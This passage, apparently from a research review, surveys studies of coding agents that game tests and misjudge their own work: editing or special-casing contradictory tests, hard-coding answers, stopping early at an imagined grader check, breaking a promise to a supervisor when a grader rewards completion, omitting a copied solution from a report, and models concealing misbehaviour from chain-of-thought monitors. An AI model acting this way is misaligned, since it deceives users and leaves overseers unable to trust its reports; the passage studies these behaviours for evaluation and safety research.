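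The gap can be much larger when the visible checks are only a few examples. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents for users' recurring tasks. The builders could try their work on two example cases, and the researchers then graded it on six held-out cases, which included requirements that were stated in the request but missing from the examples. On tasks where the builders started from scratch, runs with a final score of at least 90 out of 100 on the examples averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. Held-out scores stayed low even when the builders were given more examples or told to test their work. The low scores partly reflect limited ability, since the tasks were very hard and the strongest builder averaged only 19.1. But the high scores on the examples also gave the builders little reason to keep working.

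A small gap doesn't prove good work either, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero. The gap therefore means little without the held-out pass rate. SpecBench also had no condition without visible tests, so it is weak evidence on whether access to tests caused the gap. *Building to the Test* made that comparison, but on only one task.

### Tests that contradict the request

In most tasks, correct work passes the tests, so a high score does not show whether the agent was following the request or the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separates the two by changing tests so that they contradict the request. A correct program then fails, and any pass means the agent put the tests first. The researchers told agents not to modify the tests and to stop and report any faulty test, but still gave them write access to the test files.

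The harder set contained 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to open-source software. When the researchers changed one expected result, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks. When they added a test that contradicted an existing one, GPT-5 passed 54 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 50 per cent and OpenAI's o3 49 per cent. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that treated the tested case differently from the rest. On short, self-contained problems with one changed result, GPT-5 passed 2.9 per cent.

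When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. For the OpenAI models, much of the behaviour seems to have depended on having no way to finish except by passing the tests.

These results concern models from 2025, but the behaviour persists in newer ones. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave newer models 20 short coding tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. One task asked for a palindrome checker that ignored punctuation and capital letters, but a test expected it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The instructions told the agent to follow the specification but also stated that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, which gave it two conflicting criteria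 for finishing.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never took the shortcut. GPT-5.6 took it in 86 per cent of its attempts, a Qwen model in 69 per cent and a DeepSeek model in 65 per cent. These three models recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95 per cent of cases but clearly disclosed it to the user in only 27 per cent.

Ozer and Nti then added one sentence saying that the specification takes priority over a conflicting test, and none of seven models took the shortcut in 280 further attempts. The agents could evidently follow the specification once they were told it took priority. Such instructions may work less well on larger jobs. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's shortcut rate from 92 to 1 per cent on short problems with contradictory tests, but only from 66 to 54 per cent on the repair tasks.

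Agents take shortcuts much less often when honest work can pass the tests. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three coding agents 154 difficult contest problems and let them read and edit most of the tests. On the 145 clear problems, GPT-5 wrote in the expected answers 0.7 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 2.1 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. On the other nine, where the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem, GPT-5 did so on four, Claude Sonnet 4 on three and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two. Nine problems is a very small sample and the models date from 2025, but the results are consistent with the idea that agents take shortcuts mainly when the tests reject honest solutions.

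A less blatant shortcut was more common. In 20.7 per cent of its attempts at the clear problems, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a partial solution, such as a program that solved small cases correctly and returned zero for large ones. Held-out tests did not reliably detect such work. Three partial solutions passed every test, including the held-out ones, and four of the 14 programs that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case.

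One model's rate of rule violations is a poor predictor of another's. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports violations in 12 of 49 passes by Claude Opus 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, and in none of 96 by GPT-6 Astra. By contrast, Ozer and Nti found that Claude did better than an OpenAI model, using other model versions and tasks.

### Hiding the tests

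Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced passes on the impossible tasks to almost zero, but the agents also did worse on the ordinary versions. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored their performance on the ordinary versions, though they could still write code to fit a faulty test.

A developer can also show some tests and hide others. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes agents handling a series of change requests for the same software. In one version of the experiment, the agents could see tests from earlier requests but not tests for the new behaviour. The visible tests raised the results of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 by 4 to 5 percentage points. They helped the agents avoid breaking existing features and revealed names and conventions that later work relied on. The improvement was about the same whether the agents built on code written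 by people or by other agents.

This arrangement suits the two kinds of test. Old tests protect existing behaviour, so an agent can use them without treating them as a description of the new job. Visible tests for the new job can also be useful, and agents do not always overfit them. In a study of separate reviewing agents, discussed later, the builder did not overfit the visible tests.

### Passing hidden tests and gaining acceptance

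Even hidden tests can cover less than a user wants. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared test results with the judgement of software maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents normally do not see the tests that grade them.

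Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. They approved 68 per cent of these. METR treated that rate as 100 per cent, so an approval rate of 34 per cent counted as 50 per cent. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests.

Some rejections concerned style or the project's coding standards, which the tests did not cover. Others involved patches that broke other code or did not fix the reported problem, which the tests had missed. The automatic grader made far fewer mistakes by rejecting valid patches. When maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues, they found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

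The comparison covers models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they would normally have, and the agents, unlike human contributors, could not revise their patches after comments. METR expected that better instructions could fix many of the problems with style and project standards. Those instructions would have to describe what the maintainers wanted, because the agent could not learn this from its test results.

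## What agents believe about their graders

An agent that cannot see its tests may still have learned from earlier tasks what graders tend to check. Here, an agent's "belief" about its grader means only information in the model, right or wrong, that can affect what the agent does.

An agent's beliefs about its grader can determine what it checks in its own work. Suppose an agent expects the grader to run a program's main function but not to try an empty file. If the agent is working for the score, it has little reason to test an empty file, whereas an agent working for the user would test one if users were likely to supply it.

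### Stopping at an imagined check

In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Yuqian Fu describes large agents that stopped early during training and evaluation. Given a task, an agent would reason about which tests the evaluation would probably run, write a couple of easy tests of its own, and finish as soon as they passed, leaving unusual cases uncovered and the real requirement unmet. On office tasks, the agent guessed roughly what the user expected and, after very few steps, handed over something that barely met that guess, when it could have done much better.

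A monitor for cheating would have caught nothing, because the agent did not change the tests, hard-code expected answers or alter the scoring. It also checked its work without being asked, as taking responsibility for a task requires. But it checked whether the work would satisfy a grader it had imagined, rather than whether it fulfilled the request.

Fu found that forcing the agent to keep going in a loop, or training it on better examples, helped a good deal. Fu also found that the problem tended to be worse in larger and more capable models. These are a practitioner's observations, without counts or a comparison group, and the explanation is based on what the agents wrote in their reasoning.

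Agents can also stop early for reasons unrelated to a grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, describes a task that required an exhaustive search of a knowledge base. Mythos 5 made one query, declared that there were no relevant papers and stopped. Readings of its internal state suggested that it had judged its budget to be nearly used up, although 2.43 million tokens (fragments of text) remained. In a long programming session, similar readings included descriptions of tiredness at the points where the model decided to wind down. A less predictable grader might help with the agents Fu describes, but it would not help an agent that misjudges its budget.

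### Reward-seeking without reward hacking

The behaviour Fu describes is a form of reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. They call a model more reward-seeking the more it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The grader may be a scoring program in training, an evaluator in a test or a monitor in everyday use.

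Reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. A model may learn in training to mark difficult tests as "skip" and do so from habit, without representing a grader at all, which is reward hacking without reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model may work carefully because it expects its grader to reward careful work, and exploit no flaw. An observer could distinguish it from a model that works carefully for the user's sake only when what the grader rewards differs from what the user wants, or when the model thinks it isn't being graded.

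### Reasoning about oversight

Some models write about their graders in their chain of thought, the reasoning they produce before acting. OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026) follows such reasoning through a part of o3's training that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. A model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario of its task.

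In one test, the researchers gave the model a programming task it could not complete. The model considered whether hidden tests would run after submission and expose its way around the requirements. The researchers also tested alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share of attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although its training had included no tasks of that kind. On tests of engineering skill this share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense also rose.

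Longer reasoning does not explain the rise, since metagaming also increased in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same. The model also began searching its surroundings for a grader more often, but thinking more about graders did not reliably make it behave worse. Successful reward hacking in the training tasks remained very rare over the same period, and in one alignment test misbehaviour was about as common at the end as at the start.

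Later alignment training had uneven effects. On the impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent of attempts. In a test that pressures the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and misbehaviour from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had come to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

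Written reasoning about graders was rare in everyday use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of sampled conversations with OpenAI's internal coding agents and about 0.03 per cent of sampled ChatGPT replies. Rates from obvious tests are therefore a poor guide to how often agents write such reasoning in ordinary work.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A model's written reasoning may leave out beliefs it acts on and include thoughts about a grader that don't affect its behaviour, so Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs and observed whether its behaviour followed. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but models tend to suspect a trick. In one such attempt, GPT-5.5 thought the conflict between grader and user was a test and wrote code in the user's style, so it was unclear whom it was trying to please.

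The researchers instead used synthetic document finetuning, which continues a model's training on invented articles, memos and textbooks that present a false claim as fact. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed a model acting on it, so the trained model had no behaviour to imitate.

One invented belief is not enough. A model that learns of the grader's taste for some style and adopts it may be pleasing the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. Preliminary experiments ran into exactly this. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The final method therefore sets the grader against another authority:

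1. Choose a feature of code with no right answer, such as whether a Python program builds a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a loop.
2. Train one copy of the model on about 4,600 documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and a similar number in which the developer's leadership wants loops.
3. Train another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
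4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The grader gap is the difference between the two copies:

gap = *R*(*G_f*, *D_¬f*) − *R*(*G_¬f*, *D_f*).

Here *R* is the share of programs that have the feature *f*, and ¬*f* is its opposite. The brackets show the preferences of the grader *G* and the other authority *D* in that copy's documents. If 90 per cent of programs contain comprehensions when the grader prefers them, and 30 per cent when the leadership prefers them instead, the gap is 60 percentage points. The gap is zero for a model that follows neither authority and negative for one that follows the leadership.

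To test the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for each version. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attributed this to weak training of that version and to the original model's existing lean towards the grader. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that a change in the gap is more trustworthy than the size of any single gap.

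### How the gap changed during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of o3's capabilities training, again without safety training. They compared four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, which served as a control because a model has little reason to care about it when coding. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three features of style and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

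To average results across features, the researchers compared log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of programs with the feature to programs without it. Unlike the plain gap, a difference in log-odds can still be large when nearly every program already has the feature.

The average gap rose between the early and late checkpoints for every pair that included the grader, and changed comparatively little for the other pairs. If later checkpoints had only become more responsive to whatever their documents described, all the gaps should have grown. The rise was pronounced on short Python tasks, but smaller and less certain on longer programming exercises that the model solved as an agent. This weaker result matters because those exercises most resemble the work of coding agents. The researchers suspect that models recall the invented facts less often in complex settings, which would hide a real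 effect, but have not established this.

Because quotation marks and loops matter little to most users, the researchers repeated the procedure with a more serious conflict, between honesty and finishing the task. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. The agent then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task.

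| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The effect was also small early and large late in a test where the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports.

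Before this extra training, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as the copy that expected a reward for completion. This is consistent with the checkpoint already believing that its grader rewarded completion, but a habit of finishing tasks would produce the same behaviour.

Given these results, an agent like the late checkpoint might admit to a failed check when it expects a reward for honesty and hide the failure when it expects a reward for a finished job. The version of o3 that OpenAI released had gone through safety training, so the percentages do not describe it.

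The grader gap also grew in models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheated. In Kimi K2.5 it rose from 2 to 15 points. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned more than that one way to cheat. Training that rewards hacking can evidently strengthen reward-seeking, even though a model can show either behaviour without the other.

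### Objections to the method

The extra training produces a new model, but the conclusions are about the original. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs, and they did not broadly compare the models' behaviour before and after. The documents about one authority may also have been more convincing than those about another. The researchers answer that this could distort a single gap but not the change from one checkpoint to the next, since every checkpoint learned from the same documents. This is a good answer unless later checkpoints absorb such documents differently. The researchers found that neither this possibility nor longer reasoning adequately explained the rise.

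On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* asked whether the method works only because nobody has yet trained models to distrust invented documents. One of the researchers replied that it might fail on future models that are better at examining themselves or noticing false information, and that developers could probably already train current models to recognise such false facts.

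Another commenter objected that the study observes behaviour without identifying what inside the model produces it. The commenter also doubted that a policy on quotation marks was a fair test of loyalty to a company's leadership. The honesty experiment largely answers this second objection, because a company's leadership might well demand honesty, and the late checkpoint still followed the grader. Finally, the commenter expected safety training to make models side more with the leadership, but conceded that the original gpt-oss-120b had gone through it and leaned towards the grader anyway.

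Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* criticises the concept itself, arguing that a model that cares about reward in particular is only one possibility, and that several neighbouring motives are at least as plausible and carry different risks. The grader gap cannot separate such motives, because a model will follow the grader whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or wants to avoid changes to its parameters. The distinction may matter little to a user who receives badly checked work. It matters more for predicting what an agent will do when no grader is present, since the two motives could then lead to different behaviour.

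### Reading grader awareness from a model's activations

Grader awareness need not affect a model's behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic looked for signs of it in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. For each coding attempt in training, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's output and used a tool called a natural language autoencoder to turn the activations at those tokens into short text descriptions. A Claude model then judged, from the descriptions and their context, whether the attempt involved grader awareness that the model being trained had not put into words.

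It also distinguished "nominal" awareness, in which the agent only registers that a grader exists, from "exploitative" awareness, in which the agent considers how the grader will interpret an action. In an example elsewhere in the card, a coding agent found the finished solution in the project's history and copied from it, which its task did not forbid. In its visible reasoning, the agent presented the choice as ordinary engineering, but the internal description referred to reasoning that must look like good engineering practice and not just like "matching the grader". The agent's final report did not mention the copied solution.

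Anthropic divided its coding environments by the risk that a model could raise its reward by exploiting a grader that is itself a model. Nominal and exploitative awareness of the grader were both considerably more common in high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. Most of the awareness was nominal. Both kinds became more common during training, chiefly in the high-risk environments, and nominal awareness rose more. A monitor that read only the chain of thought also recorded a rise, but it missed most of the cases that readings of the model's internals picked up.

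The autoencoder's output is sometimes made up, so Anthropic looked for the same pattern with a second method. The researchers compared the model's activations on a phrase about writing code with those on a version that added training and grading. The difference is a direction in activation space that roughly corresponds to grader awareness. Activations in the high-risk environments lay further along that direction, particularly in attempts the autoencoder had flagged for grader awareness, so the two methods support each other. A third method, sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, did not detect grader awareness.

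To find out whether the awareness affected behaviour, the researchers reduced it while the model worked, a technique called steering. They pushed the activations away from the grader direction, gently enough that the quality of the output hardly suffered, and counted three habits in the text that the model wrote for users:

- It flagged minor decisions as judgement calls.
- It drew attention to its own good conduct.
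- It declared that it had followed the user's instructions.

All three became less frequent, and the model's reward for behaviour also fell. Steering with the direction that most specifically represented exploiting a judge lowered this reward the most. Steering mainly changed how the model presented its work, and had less effect on what its solutions contained or how it built them.

For self-verification, this finding is narrower than the grader gap because it concerns the model's declarations that it followed the instructions, which it can make without checking. At least some of these declarations apparently depended on the model expecting a grade. Anthropic did not quantify other effects of steering, such as changes in how many tests the model ran, so it is unclear whether grader awareness makes an agent check more, less or differently. The researchers also did not test whether strengthening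 this awareness increases exploitation.

Anthropic also compared training with real use, and found little grader awareness in records of its own everyday work with the model. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to resemble that work, the three habits became much less common, but awareness fell only modestly. Something about the training prompts other than their effect on grader awareness must therefore contribute to the habits.

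All of the training and steering results come from a different version of the model than the final Mythos 5. Anthropic warns that the two versions differ in important ways and that the final model might give significantly different results. The company found no sign that grader awareness had seriously harmed the model's alignment, but considers this awareness worth monitoring because it could affect how behaviour carries over from training to use.

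### Later models

Two system cards from September 2026 are mostly consistent with this picture. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 counts grader awareness only when the model put it into words during training. This stated awareness was more common in agentic coding than in alignment environments, and about as common as in Claude Opus 5 on matched coding tasks. Yet Mythos 5.1 successfully cheated in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent Claude model, which is further evidence that grader awareness can occur without reward hacking.

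On metagaming, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote about oversight more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in some evaluations and less often in others. This reasoning increased slightly during Astra's training, by an amount that varied with the data. The card also introduces "oversight gaming", in which a model acts on its reasoning about oversight in a way that makes a test result misleading. A monitor identifies it from the chain of thought, but OpenAI cautions that this does not establish what caused the behaviour.

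The card includes a rough check on whether good behaviour depends on suspecting a test. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 tasks from its employees' past work with coding agents, using simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6 per cent of cases and Sol's in 2.8 per cent. Astra also took 53 per cent fewer seriously misaligned actions than Sol, such as deleting stored data without asking. When OpenAI excluded every case where either model had written about an evaluation, the reduction was about 57 per cent, so Astra's advantage did not come from the cases where it wrote that it might be in a test.

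An unwritten suspicion could still have played a part, and this is becoming harder to rule out. OpenAI found that Astra can control the contents of its chain of thought much better than earlier models and is less likely to reveal misbehaviour there. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 also controls its written reasoning more reliably than most earlier Claude models. If a model mentions its grader less often in its reasoning, it could therefore be thinking about the grader less, or only writing about it less.

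## How agents check their own work and where the checks fail

An agent's beliefs about its grader can affect which checks it runs, but self-verification can also fail when no grader is involved. The agent may choose a check that cannot expose the fault, dismiss the result, or find an error it cannot fix.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, reproduce a short attempt in which everything went well. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, had to finish a proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* for natural numbers. The proof was written for Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. The attempt went through six stages:

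1. The agent filled both gaps in the proof, which gave it a candidate solution.
2. It chose a check, which was to run Coq's compiler and see whether a compiled file appeared.
3. The result was an error at line 13 and no compiled file.
4. The agent worked out that it had applied an assumption in the wrong direction, and repaired that step.
5. It rechecked the proof by compiling it again, this time without an error.
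6. It stopped and declared the task complete.

The benchmark's official grader rejected the first proof and accepted the second. The compiler made this check unusually dependable because Coq's rules determine whether a proof is valid and the agent did not have to supply the right answer itself.

### How often each stage succeeds

The record of an attempt shows whether an agent's check passed, but not whether the work was correct at that moment, and benchmarks normally score only the final result. To find out, Luo and colleagues replayed attempts. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and several small Qwen models, each made three attempts at the 89 command-line tasks in TerminalBench 2.1. Three language models, one of which (GLM-5.2) was also among the ten, read each record and located the command that completed the first candidate solution. The researchers then repeated the recorded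 commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official grader. This produced a usable score in 98 per cent of the 2,549 cases they tried.

The labelling models also recorded whether the agent's first round of checks, before any repair, exposed an error, passed, or gave no usable result, for instance because a command timed out. The researchers calculated seven measures from these labels and scores.

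| Measure | Definition | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification trigger rate | Share of candidates that the agent checked | 99.5% | 98.1–100% |
| Verification outcome rate | Share of attempted checks with a usable result | 99.4% | 98.8–100% |
| Error detection rate | Share of incorrect candidates in which the check exposed an error | 61.4% | 48.9–71.5% |
| Error-signal precision | Share of error signals for which the candidate really was incorrect | 92.7% | 85.5–98.7% |
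| Correct pass rate | Share of correct candidates that passed the check | 90.3% | 86.8–93.1% |
| Verification pass reliability | Share of passes for which the candidate really was correct | 51.5% | 29.8–67.3% |
| Repair success rate | Share of detected errors that the agent turned into a correct final solution | 49.4% | 23.7–75.7% |

Agents almost never skipped checking, but any deliberate check of a single requirement counted, even listing a directory to see whether a file existed.

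The software around the models may also have contributed to the checking. All the attempts used Terminus-2, which gives the model one terminal and requires it to write an analysis, a plan and commands at every turn. Its basic instructions do not mention testing or verification, so Luo and colleagues reasonably infer that the models chose to check. But having to write an analysis at every turn may itself encourage checking. Confirmation prompts, which the labelling rules mention but do not count as checks, could also have led an agent to run one. The researchers did not repeat the diagnosis with other software.

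Some of the strongest models detected the smallest share of their own errors. GPT-5.5 caught 49.6 per cent of its incorrect candidates, while the smaller Qwen3.5-9B caught 69.8 per cent. Qwen3.5-9B is probably not the better checker, because only 12 per cent of its candidates were correct, against 49 per cent for GPT-5.5, and many of its errors may have been obvious, such as programs that crashed. Researchers would have to give models the same faulty work to compare them as checkers.

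Stronger models were better at repair. GPT-5.5 fixed 75.5 per cent of the errors it detected, while Qwen3.5-9B fixed 23.7 per cent. Across the ten models, repair success correlated strongly with the final score (0.98). This correlation does not show how much better repair alone would raise scores, because a capable model tends to do well on both measures and each successful repair counts towards the final score. Luo and colleagues then raised the scores of three smaller models by training them on demonstrations of checking and repair.

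On average, 32 per cent of first candidates and 57 per cent of final solutions were correct, a gain of 25 percentage points. The product of each model's share of incorrect candidates, its detection rate and its repair rate accounts for 18 or 19 of those points. Most of the rest probably came from candidates that passed the first round of checks and that the agent improved anyway. Labelling errors may also explain some of it, since the labelling models matched hand-corrected labels only 77 to 87 per cent of the time.

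### What a pass is worth

A correct candidate passed about 90 per cent of the time, yet a candidate that passed was correct only about half the time. The two figures are compatible because most candidates were incorrect. Let *a* be the share of candidates that are correct, *c* the correct pass rate and *d* the detection rate. Leaving aside checks with no usable result, the probability that a passing candidate is correct is

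*ac* / (*ac* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)).

If 31 of 100 candidates are correct, which is close to the average in the study, about 28 of them pass the check. The check also passes 39 per cent of the 69 incorrect candidates, or about 27, so a candidate that passes has a 51 per cent chance of being correct. If 80 of the 100 are correct, the same check passes 72 correct candidates and 8 incorrect ones, and that chance rises to about 90 per cent.

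A check's alarms become less reliable as more candidates are correct. With 31 correct candidates, the check raises about 45 alarms, 42 of them justified. With 80, it raises about 20, only 12 of them justified. There is therefore more reason to question a failing result when the agent is usually right, and a passing result when it is usually wrong.

The second example assumes that an agent with better candidates still detects 61 per cent of its errors, but the results for GPT-5.5 suggest that it might not. With GPT-5.5's own rates, about 88 per cent of the candidates that pass would be correct instead of 90 per cent, so the share of correct candidates matters far more here than the difference in detection. An agent with only 31 correct candidates out of 100 could also reach 90 per cent by checking better, but it would have to catch about 66 of the 69 incorrect candidates instead of 42.

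### When the code and the tests share a mistake

Suppose a shop asks for a program that accepts returns within 30 days of delivery, and the agent misreads this as 30 days from the order. The agent writes a test with an order on 1 March, delivery on 10 March and a return on 5 April. The agent expects the program to refuse the return, because 35 days have passed since the order. The program does, so the test passes. But the return came only 26 days after delivery, so the program should have accepted it.

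The code and the test agree because both come from the same misreading, and fifty more tests based on it would also pass. If such misreadings cause 30 per cent of an agent's incorrect candidates, tests based on the agent's own reading can detect at most 70 per cent of those candidates, however many tests it writes. To expose the mistake, the agent needs an expected result that does not depend on its own reading, such as an example in the request or a test the shop's programmers wrote earlier.

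Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TDD-Agent*, had three models write 455 missing functions for real Python projects. Each model wrote its tests first and could then revise both tests and code for up to ten rounds, while the projects' own tests stayed hidden. In most failures, the finished code passed the agent's tests but failed the hidden ones. The researchers then ran the agents' tests on the correct functions. Some passed, so they were valid but too weak to expose the fault, perhaps only because the agent did not think of a case. Others failed because they required incorrect behaviour, which is what a misreading shared by the tests and the code would produce.

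Tests of this quality also complicate repair, because the error may be in the test rather than the code. When Yu and colleagues let the agent change only its code after the first tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 79.6 per cent of the problems. When it could also correct the tests, it solved 90.8 per cent. The risk is that an agent with this freedom could discard a good test to keep bad code, or break good code to satisfy a bad test. The researchers found such mistakes in 3 to 8 per cent of the failed cases, depending on the model.

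The three models also differed in when they stopped. DeepSeek-V3.2 rarely stopped after the first pass and gained the most from later rounds. GPT-5-mini stopped much sooner but generally waited for its tests to pass, while a small Qwen model sometimes stopped with its tests still failing. After each pass, the software suggested that the agent consider whether its tests were comprehensive, so DeepSeek was at least partly prompted to continue.

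Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, provide more direct evidence that faulty code leads models to write worse tests. They collected faulty programs that five models had written for Python exercises and excluded those whose faults the existing tests exposed too easily. In one condition, the model wrote tests for the faulty program, which appeared in the conversation as its own earlier answer. In the other, the model wrote tests in a new conversation from the task description alone. A fault counted as detected only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

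Tests written after the code detected about 14 per cent of the faults, and tests written from the description alone detected about 25 per cent. All five models showed this difference. In another comparison, giving models the description along with the faulty code raised detection by only about 2 percentage points over giving them the code alone. Once they saw the code, the models seem to have relied on it more than on the description.

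Neither the number of tests nor the amount of code they ran explains the difference. In both conditions, the tests ran at least 95 per cent of the program's lines on average. When Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the code and reviewed its tests with a list of questions, it wrote almost twice as many tests as it did from the description alone, but they detected fewer faults. In many cases, tests written from the description triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently than tests written after the code, yet detected it more often. The tests written after the code must therefore often have reached the fault but expected the wrong result. Konstantinou and colleagues did not examine the expected results directly, but the same misreading behind both the code and the tests would produce this pattern.

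The models missed three-quarters of the faults even when they couldn't see the code, partly because hard faults were selected. A model may also misread a description the same way when it writes the code and when it writes the tests, so the two can still agree on a mistake when the code is hidden. The exercises were short and most of the models were small, so the size of the effect may differ for a strong agent working in a large project.

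### Passing tests on a growing feature

In large projects, an agent's own earlier work is another source of mistaken expectations. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 73 software features reconstructed from the histories of open-source projects. Agents built each feature in two to ten stages. At each stage, the agent received a specification and extended its own code without learning whether that code had passed the hidden tests. The ten agents included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

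Agents ended 73.8 per cent of the stages with their own tests passing. The hidden tests of the new behaviour passed in only 52.7 per cent of those stages, hardly more than the 50.4 per cent for all stages. When an agent's last test had failed, the hidden tests passed in 45.2 per cent of stages. For Claude Opus 5.5, the most successful agent, the result of its own last test made almost no difference (the hidden tests passed in 68.6 per cent of stages after a pass and 68.1 per cent after a failure).

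A pass was more informative in the diagnosis by Luo and colleagues, where 32 per cent of all candidates were correct, compared with 51.5 per cent of those that passed. Timing probably explains part of the difference, because Luo and colleagues recorded the first round of checks, whereas FeatureArc recorded the last result before the agent stopped. An agent that keeps working until its tests pass will usually end with a pass, whether it has fixed everything or only what its tests cover. FeatureArc's standard was also demanding, since a typical stage changed more than 400 lines in the original project and a single failed hidden test was enough to fail the stage.

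Timing also helps explain why a failed test at the end of a stage meant so little. Agents fix the failures they take seriously, so those that remain are mostly ones they have decided to ignore. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failed test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or existed before it started. It could have checked the second claim by running the same test on the original code, but it did so in only 23 of those cases. Some of the unchecked explanations were probably right, since many stages with a failed last test still passed the hidden tests. But the agent had presented a guess as a finding, which falls short of the truthful reporting that ownership requires.

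Agents seldom went back to their earlier work. In 94.9 per cent of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent did not notice the earlier error. Agents noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so detection was a bigger obstacle than repair. After a failed stage, the agent's own tests passed at the end of 713 stages, but only 24.5 per cent of these stages passed the hidden tests. Testing each new extension was too narrow a check when the code it built on was already wrong.

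In 68.4 per cent of stages, the agent's checks covered every acceptance criterion, meaning every condition the specification listed for accepting the work, but 45 per cent of those stages still failed the hidden tests. Wang and colleagues examined 239 failures in which the checks covered every criterion, the agent's tests passed and the stage did not immediately follow a failed one. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused 54.4 per cent of these failures, and a missed case or partly implemented behaviour caused another 24.3 per cent.

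Hidden tests can be unfair, so one of the researchers examined the first failed expectation in 60 of these stages. Of these expectations, 34 were explicit in the specifications, 12 were implied by them, and 14 followed from the existing code, so the agents had the information they needed. These cases are consistent with shared misreading in realistic projects, although the main category also includes ordinary logic errors.

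Some failures were easy to detect. In 228 stages, the hidden tests could not be compiled against the agent's code, most often because a name was missing or a function had the wrong form. About three-quarters of the missing names appeared in a specification the agent had already received, so it could have caught those omissions by searching its finished code for the names.

Much of this analysis depends on labels from three language models, one of which was also one of the agents tested. The labels agreed with a researcher's independent judgement in 89 to 97 per cent of comparisons about the agents' behaviour.

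### Whether writing tests changes the result

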